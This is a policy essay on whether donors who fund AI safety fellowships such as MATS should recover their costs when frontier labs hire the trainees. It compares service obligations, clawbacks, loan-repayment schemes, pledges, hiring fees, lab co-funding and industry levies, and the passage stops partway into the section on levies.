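# Recovering the cost of AI safety training when frontier labs hire the trainees

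## Who pays for AI safety training and where the trainees go

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals that diverge from what their makers intended. Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are training programmes funded mainly by donors rather than by trainees or their future employers. Some of them later take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When that happens, a charity has paid to train the staff of a far richer company. Recoupment is any arrangement by which a funder gets back money or service for training it paid for. Whether AI safety funders should attempt it depends first on how much the training costs and how many trainees the labs hire.

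### What a fellowship provides and what it costs

The largest of these programmes is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit that has run since late 2021 and pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher. Many of these mentors work at frontier labs. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows share an office, and each has a research manager who checks on progress, helps with stalled projects and gives career advice. The autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December 2026, lasted ten weeks. MATS paid those fellows $5,000 a month and nearly doubled the monthly computing budget, to $8,000.

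After the first 12 weeks, about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, which is also fully funded. To continue, they need their mentor's endorsement and reviewers' approval of their work so far. According to MATS (2026), the extension accounts for roughly 60% of all the time that fellows spend in the programme. A fellow who takes the longest extension receives about 15 months of support in total, so any bill for the training would depend heavily on whether it included the extension.

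About $20.0 million of the roughly $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025 listed on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page came from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and its partner foundation Good Ventures. AI companies appear in the accounts only as donors of computing credits and model access, and the largest of these gifts was worth $120,000. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work in general. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, the team responsible for developing talent gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and MATS was among its biggest grantees. While it was still called Open Philanthropy, the funder also listed BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's bootcamps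 among the training it had funded. If Coefficient Giving attached conditions to its grants, they would therefore reach a large part of the field at once.

The cost per fellow is less certain. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, put the cost of adding one more fellow at $40,800 while raising money for the 2026 programmes. That leaves out much of what MATS would spend on staff and premises anyway. It also looks too low to include the extension, because the stipend and computing for the first 12 weeks already come to $27,000, and six more months at $5,000 a month would add $30,000 for everyone who stayed on. Dividing the 2025 gifts by the roughly 200 fellows a year that MATS was then supporting gives a little over $100,000 each. This estimate is crude because gifts received in one year may pay for the next year's growth. A funder seeking its money back could defend either figure, though the second is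 more than twice the first.

### Where the alumni go

MATS said in its summer 2026 announcement that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that it had supported 446 fellows over four years. Kidd applied the 80% figure only to alumni from before 2025. Neither published how MATS traced alumni, how many it failed to trace, or what it counted as safety work. If a post on a lab's safety team counts, as it did in an earlier MATS survey, the figure combines people at labs with those at charities, universities and government institutes, so it doesn't show how many the labs have hired.

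Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the closest thing to an outside count. Its dataset covers 647 people who had attended, or were then attending, one of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay roughly estimates that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the labs' explicit safety teams. He extracted the career data partly with AI tools and judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. He regards the results only as a guide to direction.

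The 4.5% would include a lab's lawyers, policy staff and recruiters, so it does not measure how many people are making AI more powerful. The share is also lower because the sample includes current fellows, who have not yet taken their next job, and because several of the nine programmes prepare people for policy work, where labs are a less obvious destination. This effect is limited, though, because even if all 30 had come through MATS, they would make up about 14% of the MATS fellows in the dataset.

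Clay also found that 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship. Two or three programmes may therefore have each paid for part of the same researcher's training, and a lab could reasonably ask which of them it owed.

Older survey data give a lower figure for capabilities work, the field's term for research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those eligible, and chose their own category. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems to their intended goals, or safely contained), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Lab safety staff generally chose the first category, so the survey has no separate figure for labs. The survey is also dated,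 because MATS and the labs have both grown several times over since those cohorts.

The survey illustrates well how much depends on how a job is labelled. Three alumni chose "capabilities", two of them too late for the main statistics, and MATS published their job descriptions. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining", also at Anthropic. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve safety. A rule that penalised capabilities work would have to classify all three jobs, and the second doesn't fit clearly on either side. People also change roles. MATS has described an alumnus who joined a lab's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as possible, so a count taken before the transfer would have recorded that person under capabilities.

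A later figure is higher. In the discussion beneath *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a commenter speaking for MATS cited the programme's long-run career data and put the ratio of alumni in safety roles to alumni in capabilities roles at 8 to 1. Combined with the 80% headline figure, that would mean about one alumnus in ten works on capabilities, though not necessarily at a frontier lab. The commenter didn't explain how the ratio was calculated, but one in ten is compatible with Clay's numbers, and MATS has no incentive to exaggerate the problem.

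Some published figures are much higher, but they deserve little weight. MATS's analysis of an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has a column headed "frontier lab", with values from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. The survey was opt-in and drew 123 replies. The analysis used 106 of them, split into groups of 4 to 20 people. The column is not clearly defined and overlaps with another for AI safety organisations. In the latest cohort, 94% of respondents fell under "AI safety org" and 100% under "frontier lab", so the column does not measure the share of alumni whose main employer is a lab. MATS's analysts treat the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact, since engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

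Trainees who wanted a lab job also didn't necessarily get one, at least until recently. MATS reviewed a group of fellows who did the extension in spring 2024 and reported that most had aimed for a frontier lab, but that it could find no clear case of anyone who had planned such a move and made it by December 2024.

No published figure gives the number of alumni at each lab, divided into safety roles and all others, though the whole dispute depends on that count. MATS staff said in 2024 that they were tracing where every alumnus had ended up and would share the results separately. Clay lists which fellowships feed which labs among the questions his dataset could still answer. Until someone publishes the count, the number of alumni on lab safety teams is unknown, and it could easily be larger than the number working on capabilities.

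Even a perfect count of placements would not show what the training changed. Kidd has said that MATS aims mainly to help people already heading into the field get there faster, and that many of the applicants it turns away are already proficient researchers or engineers. A high placement rate may therefore reflect who got in more than what they learned (a selection effect). This also weakens some claims for repayment. If a lab would have hired the same person a year later without the fellowship, the funder's money got the lab that researcher a year sooner, which is worth something, but less than a researcher the lab would not otherwise have hired.

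### Three different complaints

People who object to fellows joining labs often treat three grievances as one. These grievances apply to different people, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

One complaint is that the lab got the training for free. That overstates things slightly, since lab employees give their time as mentors. The complaint applies to every fellow a lab hires, including those who go straight onto its safety team, whether their work is good or bad for the world. There is little doubt that labs could pay. Anthropic runs a residency for senior people new to the field that pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and MATS's marginal cost per fellow equals four to six weeks of a resident's pay. The natural remedy is a payment from the company, which could be a levy (a compulsory charge on firms in an industry for a purpose such as training) or a hiring fee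 (which an employer pays to the organisation that trained its recruit). A more serious weakness in the complaint is that the funder may have got what it wanted. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes a researcher at Google DeepMind and another working on alignment at OpenAI among its examples of success. MATS has also called it "generally good" to help researchers get hired onto lab safety teams.

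Another grievance is that the researcher left independent work. The charities, universities and government bodies that study or check the labs from outside lose a researcher, even if that person does excellent safety work at the new job. MATS has acknowledged part of this worry, namely that young researchers inside a lab may come to share its outlook or find it hard to raise the alarm. Money from the lab helps only if the funder can use it to produce a replacement, which is slow. Kidd describes training a researcher as a long apprenticeship, with many dropouts, under a small number of mentors. The remedy that fits this complaint is a service obligation, a promise to work for a set time in specified kinds of job, called qualifying jobs, in return for training or money. Someone would have to decide which jobs qualify. That would be awkward for a programme like MATS, whose director, in Cognitive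 Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, likened it to an index fund that spreads its bets across many theories of how to make AI safe.

The most serious complaint is that the researcher now advances capabilities. In 2023 MATS listed the risk of encouraging "talent that ends up furthering capabilities" among the concerns about its work. The evidence above suggests that this applies to perhaps a tenth of MATS alumni, including people at companies that are not frontier labs. A hiring fee would charge companies for the harm without preventing it, since $40,000 would hardly deter a company that pays its researchers ten times as much. A ban on lab jobs would also keep trainees out of safety teams. A better remedy would be a condition on the work itself, perhaps backed by a clawback, which would require the trainee to repay some or all of the support if the condition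 is not met. But safety and capabilities work are hard to tell apart, as the Anthropic employee doing "alignment and pretraining" shows. Some critics also hold that much alignment research speeds up AI development anyway, in which case a job title would not show whether a trainee's work advances capabilities.

The first two complaints apply to a fellow who joins Anthropic's alignment team, but the third does not. The third, and perhaps the second, applies to a fellow who builds more powerful models at a small startup, but a charge on frontier labs would not cover that fellow.

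Funders can respond in three broad ways. They can bind the trainee through a service obligation or a clawback agreed before the fellowship begins. They can seek money from the labs through a levy, a hiring fee or voluntary co-funding of programmes the labs do not run. Or they can keep funding training without conditions and accept that some trainees will work for the labs.

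## The case for binding trainees: service obligations and repayment clauses

Donors pay for AI safety fellowships to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Fellows receive free training that can lead to a good salary for years. The argument for binding trainees is that if a fellow uses the training for work the donors never meant to support, asking the fellow to repay its cost seems no harsher than asking a graduate to repay a student loan.

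Fellows would also have agreed to the service obligation. A funder could publish the terms before anyone applied, and people who already planned to join a lab could turn the place down or pay their own way. Fellows who disliked their job could repay the support and leave. A service obligation with a repayment clause is in effect an interest-free loan, forgiven if the fellow does the work the donors hoped for. The obligation also matters to other applicants, because places are scarce and a fellow who goes straight into capabilities work has taken one that someone else might have used as intended.

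But consent means less when one funder dominates a field, because applicants would find few fellowships without Coefficient Giving's terms. The argument from the donors' purpose also depends on what that purpose was, and both MATS and Coefficient Giving have treated jobs on lab safety teams as good outcomes. A funder could choose a narrower aim, such as training researchers for universities, charities and governments, but it would have to announce this in advance. For now, the argument applies most clearly to fellows who move into capabilities work.

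### The Mechanize dispute

No one appears to have published a detailed proposal to impose a service obligation or a clawback on AI safety fellows. The idea that safety funding creates some kind of debt came up in 2025, when several researchers left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize. Donors concerned about safety had supported Epoch AI's work. Mechanize aims to automate human labour, which critics saw as speeding up what those donors worried about.

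One founder reported that a prominent member of the effective altruism movement, a major funder of AI safety, had publicly called the founder a sellout and a traitor for starting an AI company, Mechanize. A critic replied that the real charge was that the founder had accepted money meant to make AI safer and was allegedly using the results to do the opposite, though the critic admitted not knowing which results Mechanize was using.

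Other people thought the funders had misread Epoch AI. Matthew Barnett, one of those who left, had argued openly that faster AI development would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today. Some commenters concluded that funders should examine an organisation's outlook more closely before funding its projects. Another asked whether people who benefit from safety funding have a duty to avoid drastic steps that most informed people in the field consider harmful, and thought any such duty would not be absolute. Neither closer vetting nor a moral duty of this kind requires a contract.

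A clause in a fellowship agreement would not have covered the founders, because they were employees of an organisation that received grants. To bind them, a donor would have had to make Epoch AI restrict what its staff did after they left. Someone who, like Barnett, sincerely believes that faster AI is good for the world could also accept a clause about "benefiting humanity" and then join a company like Mechanize, so an effective clause would have to name the work it ruled out.

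The four designs that follow therefore come from other fields. A funder can pay first and require service afterwards, make a grant that becomes a loan, pay only once the service is done, or ask for a pledge that it does not enforce. The first three have no counterpart in AI safety. The moral duty that the commenter raised resembles the fourth, but nobody seems to have turned it into a pledge for fellows to sign.

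### Money first, service afterwards

The National Health Service Corps is a US federal programme that places doctors, dentists and other clinicians in areas short of medical staff. Its scholarships pay tuition, fees and a monthly stipend for up to four years. The student signs a contract, trains, and then takes a job at an approved site in a shortage area. HRSA, the agency that runs the Corps, requires at least two years of service, even in return for one year of support (*National Health Service Corps Scholarship Program*, 2025). The agency expected to make about 180 awards that year, and in the past it has been able to fund roughly 10% of applications. It advises students to apply only if they are committed to primary care and able to move where the Corps needs them.

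Congress wrote the penalties into section 254o of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. A student who drops out or fails academically repays only what the government has spent. A scholar who completes the training but not the service owes much more:

A = 3F(t − s)/t

Here A is the amount due, and F is the sum the government paid plus interest at the highest legal rate. The scholar owed t months of service and completed s of them. A scholar who never starts owes three times F, and one who serves half the time owes one and a half times F. Because F includes interest, the formula triples the interest as well.

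These terms are harsher than the argument from consent implies. A scholar can cancel the contract by repaying everything at face value, but must request this at least 30 days before the end of the school year it covers. After that, a graduate who would rather work elsewhere pays the tripled sum. The size of the penalty suggests that Congress wanted clinicians in shortage areas more than it wanted refunds.

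The government also has unusual powers to collect. The debt normally falls due within a year. Officials can deduct unpaid amounts from a doctor's Medicare payments, and must send delinquent debts to collection agencies and report them to credit agencies. The government can sue to collect at any time. Bankruptcy can't clear the debt for the first seven years, and can clear it after that only if a court finds that enforcing it would be unconscionable. The government can waive the obligation when service is impossible or would cause extreme hardship, and the obligation ends if the doctor dies.

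*United States v. Vanhorn* shows that the process can still take a long time. The government agreed to delay collecting from a doctor who owed service, and it assigned her to a clinic in Amarillo, Texas, but she never reported for work. In 1988 it signed another agreement with her, but she failed to obtain an approved post. It then sued her for $183,953, including the tripled penalty. A charity would have none of the government's special collection powers, and whether a court would enforce its contract at all is a separate question of contract law.

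The Corps also trains people for much longer than an AI safety fellowship does. Two years of service in return for a 12-week fellowship would mean more than eight months of work for each month of training. The Corps can point its scholars to a list of approved sites, whereas an AI safety fellow would have to win a job at one of the few independent organisations. A funder that required such a job would need a rule for fellows who looked for one and failed.

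The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, imposes a gentler obligation. Its National Research Service Awards pay for research training, and some recipients must do a month of research or teaching for each month of support. This is a closer match for AI safety than the Corps, because NIH is training researchers who could take their skills to industry.

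According to the NIH grants policy (NIH 2001), the service obligation originally applied to undergraduates, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for all the support they received. In 1981 Congress removed it for undergraduates and waived the first 12 months for everyone else. In 1993 it removed the obligation for new doctoral trainees. New postdoctoral researchers now incur an obligation only for their first 12 months, and each further month of NIH training cancels one month of it, so those who train for two full years have no obligation left.

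NIH's policy records what Congress changed in 1993 but not why. One possible clue is that a committee discussed the payback provision in 1977 among the programme's administrative problems, according to the National Research Council's *Historical Overview* of the awards. Reducing paperwork is a plausible motive, but that discussion took place 16 years before the change, and it doesn't explain why postdoctoral researchers kept an obligation that doctoral students lost.

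The current rules on what counts as service are generous. According to NIH's *11.4.3 Payback*, recipients can meet the obligation through health-related research or teaching that averages at least 20 hours a week, in the United States or abroad. The research can be at a for-profit company, and unpaid work counts. "Health-related" includes fields such as agriculture and biotechnology. Treating patients does not qualify, according to NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Awards* FAQ. Recipients must start within two years and submit a yearly form, signed by a supervisor, describing their work. Those who don't serve repay a proportional share of the money, without tripling, plus interest. At most American universities, only the stipend counts towards this debt. NIH reports that most recipients meet the obligation by working.

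These terms would bind hardly anyone in an AI safety fellowship. Most MATS fellows stay for the extension, and if that counted as service, they would complete the service owed for their first 12 weeks about halfway through even a six-month extension. The others would owe roughly three months, which they could serve on a lab's safety team. NIH's system does show that a funder can track former trainees with an annual form and a small office. But the supervisor's signature would be less reliable at a frontier lab, because the supervisor certifying that the work was safety research would work for the company that benefited from it.

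### Grants that become loans, and payment after service

A funder can also make a grant that turns into a loan. The fellow signs a loan agreement at the start and reports periodically on their work. The balance shrinks each month they hold a qualifying job. If they take a different kind of job, the remaining balance becomes an ordinary debt, which they repay in instalments, perhaps with interest. The fellow can owe exactly as much as under a proportional clawback, but they are repaying a loan instead of paying damages for a broken promise. New York University's law school tested this design in an experiment on how graduates respond to debt.

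NIH's *Extramural Loan Repayment Program for Clinical Researchers (LRP-CR)* (2026) excludes any obligation that "converts to a loan" when someone fails to serve, so a researcher who incurs such a debt under another public programme can't use NIH's loan-repayment money to clear it.

Under loan repayment, the funder pays after the work is done rather than before. A researcher who already has student debt signs a contract to do at least 20 hours of research a week for two years, and the employer certifies that the researcher will have time for it. After each period of work, the supervisor confirms that the researcher did it, and NIH pays the lender directly, up to $50,000 a year. Researchers can compete for renewals of one or two years. NIH (2026) reported funding 1,434 of 1,730 applications in the latest round at a cost of $99.7 million, or about $69,500 per award.

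NIH's loan repayment has a purpose close to what some AI safety funders want. Its *Loan Repayment Programs* page describes scientists whose training costs push them out of research and into better-paid private industry or private practice. Participants must therefore work for a nonprofit or a government body, and anyone who draws a salary or research funding from a for-profit organisation is ineligible, even if their research is useful.

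NIH thus treats industry differently in its two programmes. Recipients can meet the payback duty by doing qualifying work at a drug company, but company scientists can't get loan repayment, because eligibility for that depends on the employer. A donor to AI safety training who minds losing people from independent research would want the employer rule, which is also easy to check because US charities have a recognised tax status. That rule would disqualify Anthropic's alignment team along with its pretraining team, and also for-profit safety startups. A rule based on the work would better suit a donor who minds only capabilities work, but someone would then have to judge jobs such as "alignment and pretraining".

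Paying afterwards is practical for a charity because it could stop the payments when someone left and would have no money to recover. But the funder would not recoup the cost of the fellowship, and would pay again for the service. The NIH scheme also relies on participants having student debt, and generally requires new applicants to owe at least 20% of their annual salary. An AI safety funder would probably have to offer a cash bonus for each year in a qualifying job instead, and a bonus the size of NIH's payments would have to compete with salaries at frontier labs.

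Even payment after service can carry a penalty. The Corps also has a loan-repayment programme, and the American Osteopathic Association's notice *NHSC loan repayment programs now accepting applications* (2026) gives its maximum for primary care as $75,000 for two years. Section 254o sets a different penalty for breaching these contracts than for breaching a scholarship. The clinician owes whatever the government has paid for time not served, plus $7,500 for each month not served, plus interest, with a minimum of $31,000. Federal regulations apply the same section to NIH's loan-repayment contracts. The monthly charge does not depend on the size of the award, so for someone who received little money it can be far harsher than tripling.

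Any of these designs would need a rule for people who owe service to more than one funder, since some fellows attend more than one programme. The Corps generally turns away students who already owe service elsewhere, unless the other party confirms in writing that there is no conflict and that service to the Corps comes first. NIH doesn't let researchers serve out a training award and a loan-repayment contract at the same time, and automatically postpones the service owed for the training award. AI safety funders would have to agree on a similar rule, or a fellow who attended three programmes might face three sets of terms.

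### A promise without a penalty

The Hertz Foundation funds doctoral students in science, mathematics and engineering for up to five years, with support worth up to $250,000. It asks for no service or repayment. Before receiving the award, fellows make a moral commitment to offer their skills to the United States in a national emergency. Its *Who can apply* page describes the commitment as non-binding and not a contract. The foundation does not define an emergency or tell fellows when one has arrived. Each fellow decides whether the country faces a serious enough challenge and whether they can help.

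An AI safety version might ask fellows to use their training to reduce risks from AI, and to tell the programme if they later move into capabilities work. It would cost almost nothing and need no list of qualifying jobs, so a fellow who joined a lab's safety team would not have to justify the job to a committee. It would also keep the funder in touch with alumni, which could help fill the gaps in the placement data.

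Such a promise might not change much. The Hertz pledge covers rare emergencies, when most people would agree on which side to help, whereas an AI safety pledge would cover ordinary career choices, on which people in the field disagree. The Mechanize founders had not signed a pledge, but they faced public criticism anyway and went ahead with the company. A pledge might have made the criticism harsher, but it would have done little to deter a founder who believed the company was doing good.

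### What leaving would cost a fellow

Suppose a fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing from a 12-week programme, $27,000 in total, and agrees to 24 months of service. After six months of service, the fellow joins a frontier lab in a job that doesn't qualify. A proportional clawback for the remaining 18 months is $27,000 × 18/24, or $20,250. Under the tripled scholarship formula, the fellow would owe $60,750. Both figures exclude interest.

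Under the federal penalty for loan repayment, the fellow would owe much more. At $7,500 for each of the 18 unserved months, the charge would be $135,000. If the funder had paid the whole $27,000 in advance, the fellow would also owe the $20,250 that covered those months, for a total of $155,250.

Lab pay is high enough to make the two smaller bills manageable. Anthropic's senior residents earn $350,000 to $500,000 a year, though a new fellow might earn less. At those salaries, $20,250 is two to three weeks' pay before tax, and $60,750 is six to nine weeks'. If we assume a nonprofit would have paid the same person $150,000 a year, the gap over the remaining 18 months is $300,000 at the bottom of Anthropic's range, nearly five times the tripled bill.

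The comparison doesn't depend much on that assumption. Each month of service reduces a proportional debt by F/t, which is $1,125 here, but costs the fellow a month's difference between lab and nonprofit pay. Leaving makes financial sense whenever that difference exceeds $1,125 a month, or $13,500 a year, no matter how many months remain. Tripling the debt raises the threshold to $40,500 a year. If money were the only consideration, a nonprofit would have to pay a fellow who could earn $350,000 at a lab at least $336,500 to stay under a proportional clause, and $309,500 under a tripled one.

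A larger bill would raise the threshold. For someone who leaves after six of 24 months, the table applies both formulas to different measures of what a fellowship costs. The last two columns give the yearly pay gap above which leaving is worthwhile.

| Cost counted as owed | Proportional bill | Tripled bill | Pay gap, proportional | Pay gap, tripled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stipend only: $15,000 | $11,250 | $33,750 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
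| Stipend and computing: $27,000 | $20,250 | $60,750 | $13,500 | $40,500 |
| Kidd's cost of one more fellow: $40,800 | $30,600 | $91,800 | $20,400 | $61,200 |
| 2025 gifts per fellow: about $100,000 | $75,000 | $225,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Only the last row, with tripling, comes near the $200,000 gap in the example, and a funder would struggle to justify that bill to someone who had received $15,000 in cash. Even the loan-repayment charge of $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, falls well short of the gap. Congress set these penalties with clinicians in mind, and they are small relative to AI salaries. Lengthening the obligation does not help if the sum stays fixed, because spreading it over more months lowers the penalty for skipping each one.

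A lab that wanted to hire the fellow could cover the repayment by adding $20,250 or $60,750 to the signing bonus and treating it as an ordinary hiring cost. This would buy out the service obligation, and the fellow would start the new job on the same day as if the clause had never existed. The payment might even make leaving easier, since a fellow who felt uneasy about joining a lab after accepting charitable money could consider the debt repaid.

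Supporters of a clawback can reply that it would then work as a hiring fee. The lab would pay towards training that it now gets for free, and the funder would not need the lab's agreement, because its contract is with the fellow. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 for an additional place, the tripled payment would pay for one and a half more places and the proportional payment for half a place. That is a reasonable result for a donor who objects that labs don't pay for training, but it would not satisfy one who wanted to keep the researcher in independent work or out of capabilities work.

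Unlike a true hiring fee, a buyout puts the risk on the fellow, who owes the debt whether or not the lab chooses to cover it. A researcher with several offers could probably insist that the lab pay, but one with a single offer might have to pay out of salary. Fellows who left research to care for a relative, or who joined a startup with little cash, would owe the same amount with no rich employer to cover it. The funder could waive the debt in such cases, as the government can for clinicians in extreme hardship, but it would then have to judge people's reasons for leaving as well as their jobs.

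## The case for charging the labs: levies, hiring fees and shared funding

If a funder billed the lab instead of the fellow, it would not have to judge people's reasons for leaving. The fellow would take on no debt and could still work anywhere, and the lab that gained from the training would help pay for it.

The labs can afford to pay for safety training. In June 2026 Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research into AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Huamani, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, 2026). That is nearly ten times the cash gifts MATS received in 2025.

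There are also few companies to bill, and New York has already defined them in law. Its RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies its heaviest duties to "large frontier developers". Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must also pay a pro rata share of the cost of the state office that will oversee them, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This money is for oversight, not training, but the state will soon be billing much the same companies that a training levy would cover.

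One benefit of a fellowship to a lab is information about whom to hire. By the end of the programme, a mentor has watched the fellow do research for months, which is better evidence than any interview. When the mentor works at the lab, the lab gets this evidence in return for some staff time, while donors pay the stipend.

### The poaching problem

An employer that trains someone may lose them to a rival that paid nothing for the training. If employers expect this, they will train fewer people than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. For decades, governments have used this argument to justify training levies, but many economists doubt it.

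Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, traces the doubts to the economist Gary Becker. In a perfectly competitive labour market, people with widely useful skills earn exactly what their work is worth, so a rival that hires them doesn't profit from their training. The workers receive the whole return on the training, so they should be willing to pay for it, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. If too few people train, it is probably because they can't borrow against future earnings, and the remedy is a loan.

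Stevens's answer is that many skills are useful to several employers but not to a whole market of them. Perhaps only a few firms can use the skill, or workers are slow to hear about other jobs. Firms can then pay people less than their work is worth, and whichever firm employs the worker keeps the difference. In her model, a firm's expected gain from training one more worker is

B = p(v − w)

where p is the chance that the worker stays, v is the value of the work and w is the wage. Suppose a trained researcher produces work worth $500,000 a year to any lab, earns $400,000, and has a 60% chance of staying with the lab that paid for the training. Over one year that lab can expect to gain $60,000 and its rivals $40,000. If the training costs $80,000, it is worthwhile for the labs together, but no single lab will pay for it.

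In *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition* (1994), Stevens found that the poaching problem is worst when competition for workers is "intermediate". With perfect competition, wages rise until poachers gain nothing, and with no competition, trained workers have nowhere else to go. Frontier labs probably fall in between, since they are few and compete hard for staff.

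The harder the labs compete for researchers, the weaker the case for charging them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab with donor funding and a budget under $3 million a year, has lost staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those researchers' pay tripled or quadrupled when they moved, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). If labs pay researchers close to what they are worth, most of the return on a donor's money goes to the researcher, and the lab has taken less for free than it seems.

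In that case fairness might favour charging the researcher. In the 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed an extra tax on the foreign income of skilled emigrants from poor countries, with the proceeds going to developing countries. Under an AI safety version, alumni at labs might pay 2% of their salary. On a salary of $350,000 that is $7,000 a year, so four years of payments would cover the $27,000 that MATS spends on a summer fellow's stipend and computing. This would be easier on trainees than a fixed clawback, because people who earned little would owe little. But trainees would still be the ones paying, and a charity has no power to tax them.

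Some economists accept that labour markets are imperfect but don't support subsidies for training. Moen and Rosén (2004), in *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, modelled a market in which workers and firms take time to find each other. In their model, if firms and their employees can coordinate well, for instance through long-term contracts, poaching doesn't distort training. If they can't, people change jobs too often and get too little general training, but subsidising training makes matters worse overall.

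These models describe employers deciding how many of their own workers to train. An AI safety donor, by contrast, can get what it paid for without employing the fellow. The models also leave out the public benefit of safer AI, which is the donor's reason for paying. They do suggest why labs might spend too little on training that their rivals could use, and donors who fill the gap give labs even less reason to spend. That is a fair argument for asking the labs for money, but it doesn't establish how much to ask for.

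### What the labs pay now

Labs already voluntarily fund some outside safety work. Under co-funding, the lab decides whether to give, how much, and when to stop, so it has no charge to avoid. The recipient usually spends the money itself or passes it on as grants. Most of the money so far has gone to research projects, and little has gone to the fellowships that train researchers.

The labs' main joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, now managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund has totaled more than $10 million since October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Only part of that came from the companies, with the rest from philanthropic donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. MATS took in about twice that total in 2025 alone.

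In December 2025 the fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient was Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose chief executive is a MATS alumnus. Grants like this partly address the complaint that labs draw researchers away from independent work, because they help independent employers hire former fellows, but they do not repay the cost of training. The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly defined research projects.

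OpenAI has made a larger single gift, $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That was about a fifth of the fund's £27 million total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the gift does not influence how the fund selects projects, and only allows the fund to support more of the projects that experts had already reviewed. The institute's *The Alignment Project* page lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers, and reports awards to more than 60 projects.

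A fellowship could copy this arrangement, which puts a public body between the lab and the researcher. But the arrangement has not been a steady source of money. When OpenAI's gift became public in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* referred to a coming second round of grants. The Institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A fellowship that must commit to stipends, housing and offices months ahead would find it hard to rely on such gifts.

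Neither MATS nor the labs put a price on the time that lab employees spend mentoring, but it can be roughly estimated. If a mentor earns $400,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year and spends two hours a week with each fellow, 12 weeks of mentoring would take 24 hours per fellow, or $4,800 in salary. At five hours a week, it would cost the lab $12,000. Both figures are well below the $27,000 that donors pay directly, although finding another mentor of the same quality could cost much more than the salary suggests.

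The labs spend far more on their own fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025, according to Anthropic. They work for four months on safety questions chosen with Anthropic mentors, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic provides each fellow with about $15,000 a month for computing, and the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* notice lists a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States. At those rates, a fellow costs about $125,000 before benefits, office space and mentors' time. Two hundred fellows would cost $25 million, more than MATS received in 2025, though earlier cohorts may have had different terms.

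OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot fellowship, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It offers outside researchers a stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Fellows can work at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and should produce a substantial output, such as a paper or dataset, by the end.

Fellowships run by the labs weaken the claim that labs leave all the training to charity, but they also serve as recruitment. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time on safety. A lab that runs a fellowship chooses the research questions and the mentors, and is the first to assess the fellows. It would have less control over all of this if it gave the money to MATS instead.

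Anthropic is willing to pay a charity to train people at scale. It funds Claude Corps, a programme that places fellows in nonprofits to help them use AI, while CodePath, an education charity, recruits, trains and employs the fellows. Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows* page gives a target of 1,000 fellows in three cohorts. A third organisation, Social Finance, administers the charitable funds and evaluates the results. Labs could pay for places at MATS through a similar structure. However, Anthropic leads the overall strategy of Claude Corps, and a safety fellowship would probably want to set its own.

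### A levy on the industry

A levy would replace these gifts with a mandatory charge. In its simplest form, the tax authority collects a fixed percentage of each lab's payroll, whether or not the lab has hired any former fellows, and pays it into a common fund. An independent board spends the fund on fellowships. No one has to trace alumni or decide which programme trained them, even if they attended several.

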